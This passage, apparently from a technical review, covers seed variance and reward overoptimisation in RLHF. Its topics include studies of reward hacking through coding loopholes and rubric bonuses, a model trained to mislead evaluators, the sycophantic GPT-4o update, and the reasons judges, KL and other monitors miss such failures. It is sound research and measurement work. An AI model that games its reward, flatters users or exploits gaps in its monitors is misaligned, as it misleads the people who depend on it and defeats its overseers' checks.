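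Wen and colleagues stand by their claim, replying that truncation is common in RLHF software and that hiding the story imitates evaluators who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that the paper did not mention these choices and presented its setup as standard practice. The critics' own evidence is also narrow. They re-ran one of the paper's settings, did not repeat its human study, and could do only a few runs because each took about three days on eight GPUs.

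On balance, the experiment shows that RLHF can teach a model to mislead when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information it needs. It is much weaker evidence about pipelines where both have it. Agreement between seeds shows only that a result is stable under one program with one set of inputs.

### Test-based rewards at 7B and 32B

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, report some of the largest repeated runs. They trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models to solve programming problems, using a method related to GRPO with no KL penalty. The reward was 1 if a program passed a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The strict version used every test, while looser versions left out tests with long inputs. A slow program can pass a looser version without being a good solution, so writing slow programs is a mild exploit.

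They ran three seeds for each of three versions at both sizes, always from the same starting model. At 32B, the share of problems solved was 61.7 ± 0.5 per cent with a loose reward and 61.6 ± 0.2 per cent with the strict one. At 7B, the standard deviations were larger, about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues see this as consistent with smaller models being more sensitive to initial conditions. The evidence is weak because, with three runs on each side, one standard deviation must be more than four times the other for a single comparison to be significant at the 5 per cent level. More runs would have taken a lot of compute, since one 32B run of this kind took about 11,000 GPU-hours.

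The runs differed more in how their programs failed than in their overall scores. On hard problems, 17.3 ± 1.3 per cent of answers from the loosely trained 32B models exceeded the time or memory limit, compared with 8.7 ± 0.9 per cent for the strictly trained ones. This difference is more than six times the larger standard deviation, so the seed can't easily explain it. The share of incorrect programs under the strict reward varied more between seeds, at 49.0 ± 3.3 per cent. That standard deviation is many times the 0.2 points for the overall score, partly because the failure rates cover only hard problems.

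The consistency between seeds fits the discovery model. Slow programs are common, and even the strictly trained models wrote many of them, so every run had thousands of chances to learn whether they earned reward. The learning rate was also about one-twentieth of Huang and colleagues' rate, which may have made the runs more similar. With a learned reward, PPO users can probably expect similar consistency for common exploits such as excessive length, but these runs don't show whether it extends to exploits as rare as text without spaces.

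### Seeds that matter more than the objective

*Why2Speak* reports the opposite result. It used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One objective rewarded only correct decisions. The other also gave a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. The experiment measured this dependence by comparing decisions made after half of the original reasoning with decisions made after the same amount of neutral filler. A positive gap means the content of the reasoning affected the decision.

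With the accuracy objective, the three seeds gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. With the added bonus, they gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The means are about 0.03 and 0.08, and they differ by roughly one standard error of the difference. If the team had trained one model per objective, the apparent effect of the bonus could have ranged from −0.047 to +0.180, depending on the seeds.

Testing on more conversations wouldn't have resolved the disagreement between runs, because each of the three accuracy runs already had a statistically significant gap when the test treated conversations as independent observations. The gap was −0.070 in one run (p = 0.0015) and +0.110 in another (p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷). Both results are correct for the trained model they came from, but they support opposite conclusions about the objective. *Why2Speak* concludes that the training run is the experimental unit when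 the aim is to compare objectives.

In GRPO, a group in which every response makes the same decision produces no learning signal, so rare discoveries directly affect whether the model learns. If the model makes the right decision only 1 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of groups of eight responses contain at least one right decision, and the model learns nothing from the prompt in the other 92 per cent. This effect doesn't carry over directly to PPO, because its value model can still produce an advantage when all responses agree.

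The broader result probably carries over to PPO-based RLHF. The accuracy objective did not reward depending on the written reasoning, so nothing kept that behaviour consistent between runs. A learned reward also barely constrains many aspects of a response, and PPO runs with similar rewards could differ widely in those aspects.

### Random rewards

A random reward removes all useful guidance and leaves only the effects of the optimiser and chance. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly documented 7-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic problems with rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data.

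In the most controlled version, Mao and colleagues trained each checkpoint on fixed sets of responses that one of the two checkpoints had generated earlier. They ran each combination 16 times, for 500 updates per run.

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
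| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The second row has an extreme outlier. A mean gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs totals 72 points, and the best run alone gained 66.5, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The standard deviation must be at least 16 points, nearly all of it due to the best run. Reporting only that run would make the method look remarkable, although a single run would most likely show almost no change.

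Because the responses were fixed, the policies in this experiment never trained on new samples of their own, so the feedback loop in sampling can't explain the outlier. Random rewards, the order of updates or both must have been enough to make one run much better at using abilities the model already had. Repeating PPO on a fixed set of responses would therefore not be a reliable way to remove seed variance.

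When the mid-training checkpoint did generate its own responses during training, four of eight runs reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. The mean gain was 26.8 points, which implies that the other four finished at an average of between 8 and 17 per cent, close to or below where they began, so the mean describes none of the runs well. The mean gain was also about twice that from this checkpoint's fixed responses, as would be expected from a feedback loop, but the comparison is rough because it is between eight runs and 16.

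The starting checkpoint affected the results as much as the seed did. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. With correct rewards, nearly every run from the end-of-pretraining checkpoint improved greatly, but the final accuracies of four seeds ranged from 61.5 to 90.5 per cent.

A learned reward contains far more information than a coin toss and should pull most runs in similar directions, so these spreads are too large to use as estimates for PPO-based RLHF. The outliers here were also successes, unlike the failed outliers at Pythia 1B. But the finding that chance can lead one starting model to either of two very different outcomes still applies. This seems most likely where a learned reward is close to noise, as the 1B reward models were on the batch of comparisons where they scored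 50.8 per cent.

### The time at which reward hacking begins

Outlier runs can differ from the others only in timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which small Qwen3 models solved coding problems and could also earn the reward through a deliberate loophole. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses used the loophole. The runs covered 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 per run, which is few enough to make replication practical.

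Deng and colleagues ran ten seeds for each of eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. The onset of overoptimisation varied considerably between seeds of the same recipe. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 23.5 per cent. The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.67, so comparing two recipes using five runs each would often have put them in the wrong order.

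The onset of hacking did not depend only on how often the starting policy hacked. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point than policies that had hardly hacked at all. The order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem also changed the onset. More responses per problem made it earlier, as the discovery model would suggest, because the policy has more chances to find the loophole at each step.

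Deng and colleagues also built a simulator, SimHack, that puts the feedback loop into a simple equation. For each problem it tracks the probabilities S of a correct response, a hack or anything else. At each step it draws a random batch of responses B from these probabilities and updates them as

S(t+1) ∝ α(B)·S(t) + β(B)

The factor α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour depending on what the batch contained, and β adds new behaviour, including behaviour learned on other problems. With these terms fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the larger model's median onset with an error of 11.3 per cent. It was more accurate than an estimate from five real runs of the target recipe, partly because it averaged over 100 simulated runs, which greatly reduced sampling noise.

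A split result could also arise because runs start to hack at different times. Suppose every run of a recipe eventually starts to hack, after 200 steps on average with a standard deviation of 60. If onset times are roughly normal and a developer stops at step 150, about 20 per cent of runs will already have started hacking, but that share would approach 100 per cent with longer training. The two readable Pythia 1B runs may likewise have avoided overoptimisation only because training ended before it began.

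The pattern in these results carries over to PPO with a learned reward better than the numbers do. A response either uses a coding loophole or doesn't, and a program can detect this exactly. With a learned reward, quality can decline gradually, and there may be no clear moment of onset. The loophole was also available in every run, whereas reward models trained with different seeds may not overrate the same text. The same kind of experiment is still possible for PPO if the reward model is kept fixed. It would need enough seeds to estimate the distribution of onset times, and an independent measure of quality at regular intervals in every run.

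## How judges and other checks detect an overoptimised run

Developers can write a program to detect a known coding loophole but not to determine whether a summary is good, so they have to rely on indirect checks when the reward is learned. They could identify the failed Pythia 1B runs from a judge's win rate after training ended. Training logs, additional reward models and human readers can give earlier warnings, but each misses some kinds of failure.

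### How a judge produces a win rate

Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each policy summary with the human-written reference. They used a fixed prompt to give it the post and the two summaries in random order, and asked which summary better covered the most important points without irrelevant details.

The order is random because position bias is common. All the judges tested in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. Suppose a judge picks the first summary regardless of quality in a share p of comparisons and the better one in the rest. If the policy's summary is truly better in a share w of cases, random order gives a measured win rate of

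m = (1 − p)w + p/2

With p = 0.3 and the summaries in random order, a true win rate of 80 per cent appears as 71 per cent, and a true 10 per cent as 22 per cent. If the policy's summary always came first, the true 10 per cent would appear as 37 per cent. Random order stops position bias from favouring one side, but still leaves win rates too close to 50 per cent.

Another option is to ask the judge twice, swapping the positions of the two responses, and count contradictory verdicts as ties, as the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes. This doubles the number of judge calls and doesn't always help. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on adversarial comparisons.

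### Why a judge rejects text that the reward model overrates

The judge and the reward model both make mistakes, but PPO exploits only the reward model's. Suppose their errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ. If the policy produces text that the reward model overrates by 5 points, the judge will overrate it by 5ρ points on average. If that text is actually 3 points worse than the reference, the judge will on average score it 2 points below the reference when ρ = 0.2, and so reject it, but 1 point above when ρ = 0.8, and so prefer it. A judge can therefore be useful without being more accurate than the reward model, as long as it makes different mistakes.

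Text without spaces was probably easy for GPT-3.5 to detect because it saw each garbled summary beside a normal one, whereas the reward model scored each summary alone. Position bias also has less effect when the difference in quality is large, according to *LLMs-as-Judges*. The failed runs' win rates fit this. The measured win rate in the formula above can't fall below p/2, so a result under 20 per cent means that position decided less than 40 per cent of the comparisons.

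### Errors that the judge and reward model share

Length is the best-known preference that reward models and judges may share. In the human comparisons that Huang and colleagues used, the median chosen summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one 30, so a reward model could learn a mild preference for length from people. A judge may also favour longer answers, depending on the model. *Judging the Judges* compared answers with padded versions and found that Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama preferred the longer version (bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44), Claude preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All of them usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

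Judges can also favour a familiar style. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer text from models related to their own, even when people rate the answers equally good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* had too little data to establish whether its judges favoured their own answers.

Using a judge and a reward model from different developers reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were accurate overall. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes than a weaker one but share a larger fraction of them with a strong reward model.

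A panel of judges has a similar limitation, because the correlations between pairs of judges aren't enough to work out how often all of them are wrong together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes a proof of this. In an extreme example, three judges are each wrong half the time, and no two judges' errors are correlated. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong in one case in eight. But if the third judge is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, and all three are wrong in one case in four.

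The same work recommends measuring shared errors on responses that the optimised policy can produce. High accuracy on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy on those responses, just as the 1B reward models' validation accuracy was weak evidence of their accuracy on text without spaces.

### Comparing win rates at equal length

PPO policies usually wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, so part of their higher win rate could have come from length. To control for this, Huang and colleagues computed

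ℓ = log( summary length / reference length )

for each summary and compared win rates at equal values of ℓ. A summary as long as its reference has ℓ = 0, one twice as long has ℓ = 0.69, and one half as long has ℓ = −0.69.

These invented win rates show how the method separates length from other differences.

| | Win rate when short | Win rate when long | Share of long summaries | Overall win rate |
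|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 30% | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| PPO policy | 40% | 60% | 80% | 56% |

The PPO policy's win rate is 22 points higher than the SFT model's. If the SFT model wrote long summaries as often as the PPO policy, its win rate would rise from 34 to 46 per cent, so length accounts for 12 points of the gap and the other 10 remain at equal length.

In the real data, the PPO policies still beat the SFT models at every length. Policies trained with reward whitening had lower overall win rates, but at equal length they did about as well as the others, so their shorter summaries explain most of the difference.

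Win rates rose with length within the PPO policies too. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may simply prefer longer summaries, or that longer summaries may be better. Controlling for length doesn't show which explanation is right. If a policy improves by including an important detail that the SFT model omits, comparing at equal length removes some of that improvement.

Public leaderboards have needed similar corrections. Lambert describes a 7-billion-parameter model that appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, but such results didn't hold up in real use. AlpacaEval and another benchmark, WildBench, later added corrections for length. Human voters can also favour longer answers. In April 2025, a variant of Meta's Llama 4 that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji reached second place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers.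 The version Meta released ranked far lower.

### Models that lost skill but kept their judge scores

Length control only corrects for length, and a policy may learn something else that judges like. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by building known flaws into a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either instruction-following or health questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second grader looked for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a set format, blessings or praise of the answer itself. The reward was

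biased reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Wang and colleagues tracked the clean score separately, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus, which it did in six of eight runs. The table compares those six models with the original model and with models trained on the clean score alone. The in-domain test was IFBench for instruction-following and HealthBench for health. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of answers.

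| Domain | Reward | In-domain test | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None (original model) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Instructions | Clean | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Instructions | Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Health | None (original model) | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
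| Health | Clean | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Health | Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Health | Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| Health | Bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

All six did worse than the cleanly trained model in their own domains, but four matched or beat it on Arena-Hard, to within 0.1 points. The clearest case is the instruction model that learned to praise itself, which scored 9.6 points lower than the clean model on IFBench but 2.0 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the learned habits match the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge.

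That explanation is plausible but unproven. Each setting has only one run, and clean training itself lowered the instruction model's Arena-Hard score by 1.8 points, so a difference of 2.0 points could be due to the seed. Self-praise also lowered the health model's Arena-Hard score, so the judge did not reward it consistently. A general benchmark with one judge can miss a loss of skill that a test in the training domain detects, and the pattern across all six runs is stronger evidence of this than any single comparison.

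The judge's instructions also affect what it can detect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong models that graded against a rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The rubric left out important faults, so even an accurate grader could not count them. A single judge can miss a fault because it scores the fault favourably, its instructions don't cover it, or the test prompts don't trigger it. Statistical methods can correct a win rate for known errors, but only if the developer has trusted labels to compare against.

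### Training curves that look healthy

Running a judge takes extra compute, so it would help to be able to spot overoptimisation from the training log. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) looked for such signs in PPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. In ordinary PPO, the loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations did not show that higher rewards meant better responses.

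Comparing good and bad policies revealed three more informative measures: KL, response length and perplexity. All three changed markedly when rewards and human evaluations diverged. The overoptimised policy wrote longer responses, and its perplexity fell.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a response of n tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log π(y_t) )

where π(y_t) is the model's probability for token t given the text before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A low value can mean that the policy writes fluently or that it repeats a formula, so a fall is ambiguous.

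Comparing two models' perplexities on the same text is more informative. For text written by the policy, the KL per token is the logarithm of the ratio of the SFT model's perplexity to the policy's. The failed 1B runs had KLs of at least 0.94 and 1.6 nats per token, so the SFT model's perplexity on their summaries was at least 2.6 and 5 times the policy's. A developer who logged only the policy's perplexity could have seen a low value that looked healthy.

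Entropy is closely related to perplexity, but it averages uncertainty over all the tokens the policy could choose next, while perplexity uses only the tokens it did choose. Low entropy is a warning sign that the policy has lost variety. Some developers also add an entropy bonus to PPO's objective to preserve variety. Zheng and colleagues found that a 10 per cent change in the threshold that limits this bonus was enough to make training fail, so monitoring entropy seems safer than rewarding it.

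The distribution of rewards can be more informative than their mean. On held-out prompts, the distribution kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the policy collapsed. A developer can plot it from scores the reward model already produces and look in the tail for samples worth reading.

These measures aren't a simple test for overoptimisation, though. Early in training, length and perplexity changed in similar ways under every method that Zheng and colleagues tried, including those that later stayed stable. They also caution that a stable run isn't necessarily a better one, and that developers still need a measure that predicts final quality. A reward model's accuracy before PPO didn't predict it either. The model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO with the 200-step model gave unsatisfactory results.

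### What each signal catches and misses

| Signal | Catches | Misses | Available during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Unusually large moves from the SFT model | Harmful changes at low KL; whether a large move helped | Every batch, at no extra cost |
| Response length | Padding and answers that become too short | Faults that leave length unchanged | Every batch, at no extra cost |
| Perplexity | Predictable, formulaic text | Faults in varied text; also falls in some good runs | Every batch, at little cost |
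| Entropy | Loss of variety | Faults in varied text | Every batch, at little cost |
| Disagreement among reward models | Text that only some of them overrate | Errors they all share | Every batch, if the developer runs several |
| Score from a larger reward model | Gains that only the smaller model sees | Errors both models share | At intervals |
| Judge's win rate | Clearly bad text, including garbled text | Faults the judge likes or can't check | At intervals, at higher cost |
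| Reading samples | Unexpected faults that no metric covers | Rare faults and subtle factual errors | At intervals, but slow |

KL would have been the most useful automatic signal for the failed 1B runs. Length would probably have helped less, because the program limited every summary to 53 tokens. But no fixed KL threshold suits every recipe, since the KL at which quality peaks depends on the reward model. Comparing a run's KL with that of other seeds at the same step removes the need for one, but it requires several runs and fails if they all drift together.

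Scoring the policy with a second preference model tests the reward more directly. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each. It then trained policies against one model and scored them with both. A growing gap between the scores reveals errors specific to the first model. This test can't detect bias in how the comparisons were collected, because both halves contain it.

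*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applied the same idea to rubric rewards. Every 20 training steps, it graded the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. A growing gap between the two scores was the warning sign. If the stronger grader always scores half a point too high, the gap is half a point smaller at every step but grows by the same amount. A bias towards a feature that becomes more common during training is more dangerous. For example, if the policy's answers get longer and both graders give longer answers higher scores, both scores rise and the gap may stay the same.

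*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces a warning measure that doesn't need a second grader, the self-internalisation gap, which is computed only from the policy's own log-probabilities. The gap tracked quality scores from stronger graders and detected when a policy trained with a weak grader stopped improving. It has not been tested on PPO with a learned reward and may not work as well there.

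A judge can detect a severe failure with few comparisons. A policy with a true win rate of 20 per cent would win at least 25 of 50 comparisons only about twice in a million tries. Fifty comparisons at regular intervals would therefore have been enough to catch the 1B failures during training. Detecting a gradual decline from 60 to 57 per cent takes more than 2,000 comparisons at each checkpoint, because the difference must exceed about two standard errors.

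Reading a few samples would have been enough to catch text without spaces. Finding rarer faults takes more reading. If a fault appears in 5 per cent of responses, 20 samples have a 64 per cent chance of including it, and 60 samples have a 95 per cent chance. The reader must also recognise the fault. Someone who hasn't read the post about the loud television would find nothing wrong with a summary that blames the wrong person for the noise.

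Comparing early and late samples makes a gradual change easier to see. Wang and colleagues tested this with language models that read training logs without access to the clean score. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs with reward hacking, and showing them the reward didn't help. An agent that compared checkpoints and checked its suspicions by counting found all six. It estimated when hacking began with an average error of 20 steps. Hacking actually began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run, so a clean sample early in training would not have shown that the rest of the run was free of hacking.

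### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several checks can fail together in a deployed system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which tried to please users even by encouraging impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

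The update did well with users in A/B tests, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The new reward used the same kind of feedback, so agreeable answers were likely to score well on both. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

OpenAI considered its expert testers' doubts but released the update because the test results were good, a decision it later called wrong. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began a full rollback the next day. OpenAI has since said it will block a release on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, and will add tests for sycophancy.

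The case is good evidence that a model can pass several quantitative checks and still behave badly, but it isn't evidence of seed variance. Estimating a variance requires at least two runs of the same recipe, and OpenAI describes only the one model it released. OpenAI points to a change in the recipe, which might have made the model sycophantic with any seed. This seed might also have made the model more sycophantic than other seeds would have. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the update with new seeds and run the same sycophancy test on each model.

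## How to report runs that fail

When a judge identifies a run as overoptimised, the developer still has to decide how to count it in the published result. This decision matters most when runs split into a good group and a bad one, because the mean and standard deviation of all the runs then describe neither group. With only a few seeds, the number of failures also gives a poor estimate of how often the recipe fails.

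### Summarising a split result

Suppose four runs of one recipe, with β = 0.05, end as follows. The figures are invented but follow the pattern of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs.

| Run | Learned reward | KL (nats) | Penalised reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 14 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | 2.2 | 48% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 52 | 2.8 | 18% |
| 4 | 7.2 | 84 | 3.0 | 12% |

The mean win rate is 32 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, but every run is at least 14 points away from the mean. The median, 33 per cent, is also far from every run.

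A trimmed mean drops the runs at both extremes before averaging. Here it would drop runs 1 and 4 and give 33 per cent, leaving out one of the two failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a trimmed mean called the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. The paper deals with results summarised over many tasks, where one game with an enormous score can dominate an ordinary mean. For a single RLHF recipe, however, the outliers may be the most important result. If six of eight runs have win rates of 50 per cent and two have 15 per cent, the interquartile mean is 50 per cent because it leaves out both failures.

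The performance profile, another of their recommendations, suits split outcomes better. It gives the share of runs that score above each threshold. All four runs in the table are above 10 per cent, three are above 15, two are above 30 and none is above 50. The failure rate is one minus the profile at a chosen threshold. Any threshold from just above 18 to just below 48 per cent gives two failures in four here, so the exact choice hardly matters. When win rates are spread evenly, a developer could get almost any failure rate by moving the threshold after seeing the results, so it is safer to fix the threshold before training, for example at the SFT model's own win rate.

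The worst run's win rate, 12 per cent, shows how bad a policy the recipe can produce. This figure tends to fall as a team adds runs, so the same recipe will usually look worse after 30 runs than after three. A report therefore needs to give the number of runs alongside it. With a few dozen runs, the average win rate of the worst tenth is steadier than that of the single worst run.

A plot with one point per run is still needed alongside these summaries. With four runs, a plot or table of the individual results takes little more space than the mean and lets the reader calculate the other summaries.

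### What a few runs reveal about the failure rate

Two failures in four runs suggest a failure rate of 50 per cent, but the estimate is very loose. An exact 95 per cent interval leaves out the rates at which a result this extreme, in either direction, would have a probability below 2.5 per cent. If f is the true failure rate, the lower limit solves

P(at least 2 failures in 4) = 6f²(1 − f)² + 4f³(1 − f) + f⁴ = 0.025

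which gives f = 0.068. By symmetry the upper limit is 0.932, so the interval runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. Four runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 60 per cent, and eight with a rate of up to 37 per cent.

Comparisons between small groups are equally weak. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09 for the difference in failure rate between Huang and colleagues' 1B runs and their larger runs, but only when the two larger sizes are pooled. Comparing the 1B runs with the 6.9B runs alone gives p = 0.43. Doubling the number of runs at the same failure rates (four failures in eight 1B runs and none in sixteen larger ones) would give p = 0.007, so a fairly modest extension of the study could settle whether the difference is real.

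The chance that n runs show no failure at all is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, a team needs

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − f)

| True failure rate | No failure in 3 runs | No failure in 8 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 25% | 42% | 10% | 11 |
| 10% | 73% | 43% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 92% | 299 |

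Three seeds are a common choice, but a recipe that fails in a quarter of runs will show no failures across three seeds 42 per cent of the time. Eleven seeds would usually reveal the problem, but they would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100 runs. That rate could still matter to a company that retrains its models often.

Showing that a change to the recipe prevents failures takes far more runs than seeing one failure. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 25 to 5 per cent with 80 per cent probability, a team needs about 49 runs of each version. Banerjee and colleagues did 80 GPT-2 runs per group, which was enough to detect a difference of this size, but hardly any other PPO study has nearly that many.

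Teams should fix the number of runs in advance. If a team trains new seeds until one fails and then reports one failure in n runs, a true failure rate of 25 per cent would be reported as 46 per cent on average, because the first failure often comes on the first or second run, giving a reported rate of 100 or 50 per cent. Stopping as soon as a few seeds succeed makes the reported failure rate too low on average.

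### Comparing the means of two recipes

When some runs of a recipe succeed and others fail, the results violate the assumptions of statistical tests for comparing recipes. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances but assumes that results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. They warn that the distribution of a reinforcement-learning algorithm's performance may have several peaks.

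A small comparison can easily mislead. One study trained two algorithms on a simulated runner with five seeds each. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points. Both results indicated a difference, but the two algorithms in fact performed the same. Even when its assumptions hold, a test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive in an average of one in 20 comparisons of equal algorithms. A team that makes ten independent comparisons of this kind has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

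Tests can miss real differences too. Suppose a second recipe gives win rates of 51, 50, 49 and 48 per cent, against 50, 48, 18 and 12 for the first. The second looks clearly preferable, but Welch's test gives p = 0.18 because the first recipe's failures make its mean so uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the second recipe's advantage runs from −14 to +49 points. Agarwal and colleagues advise reporting such intervals instead of calling results "significant" or "not significant". An interval this wide shows that four runs per recipe are too few to show which is better, whereas "not significant" could be mistaken for evidence that the recipes are equally good.

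They prefer bootstrap intervals, which come from drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the observed runs. These are risky with very few runs, because the new samples can only repeat outcomes that have already occurred. For the four runs in the first table, the bootstrap interval for the mean is 15 to 49 per cent, while the usual t-interval is about 0 to 64 per cent. In tests on 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow with three runs, even though each run supplied 26 scores, whereas an RLHF experiment on one task has only one score per run.

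A power calculation estimates in advance how many seeds a comparison needs. To detect a true difference Δ when results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each recipe needs about

n = 2( (1.96 + 0.84)σ/Δ )²

runs for a test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, applies this to a measured seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 5 points. A 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per recipe, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, it notes, and almost nobody trains 100 seeds.

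With a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the split example, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 250 seeds per recipe. If preventing the failures reduced the standard deviation to 2 points, the formula would give three seeds, though it underestimates the number needed for such small groups. Occasional failures therefore make it much harder to measure any other improvement to a recipe.

### A measured noise floor

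Few teams can run dozens of seeds, but most can repeat one configuration a few times and use the spread to judge their other results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* did this after weeks of comparing training data for models that reason in Greek. It used supervised fine-tuning, not PPO, but the procedure is the same. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was wider than every data or recipe effect the team had been interpreting from single runs, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

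One of those effects concerned data selection. Training on the examples with the best-structured reasoning gave 69.5, and training on a random sample of the same size gave 69.0. The team had predicted that selection would add more than 2 points.

The noise floor is uncertain, because the standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* suggests that the low score may be an occasional failure that affects about one run in three. One failure in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1 to 91 per cent, so this is only a reasonable guess.

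A difference larger than the observed range can also arise by chance. If the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2 = 6.2 points, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 7.7 points about 21 per cent of the time. A difference between single runs would have to exceed 12 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and more if we account for the uncertainty in the 4.4.

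Conversely, repeating training runs can establish an effect smaller than the floor. For example, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes was statistically significant (p = 0.0008) because it was measured across 15 independently trained models.

The floor also depends on what the team measures. All three runs produced reasoning in Greek, with median lengths between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line was 10, 41 and 3 per cent. A PPO team would need separate floors for win rate, response length and KL. It would also need to measure them again for a new model size, since the failures Huang and colleagues reported were confined to one size.

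### Choosing the best run

Developers often train several seeds and keep one, which is sensible when the aim is to ship a good model, if they choose by the right measure. Choosing by penalised reward would select run 4 in the first table, the worst of the four.

Training more seeds and keeping the run with the highest penalised reward can make a bad final policy more likely. Suppose that a quarter of runs are overoptimised, and that these always finish with a higher penalised reward than good runs. A developer who trains one run has a 25 per cent chance of getting a bad policy. With four runs, the chance is 68 per cent, because the developer selects a bad policy whenever any of the four is overoptimised. With ten runs, it is 94 per cent.

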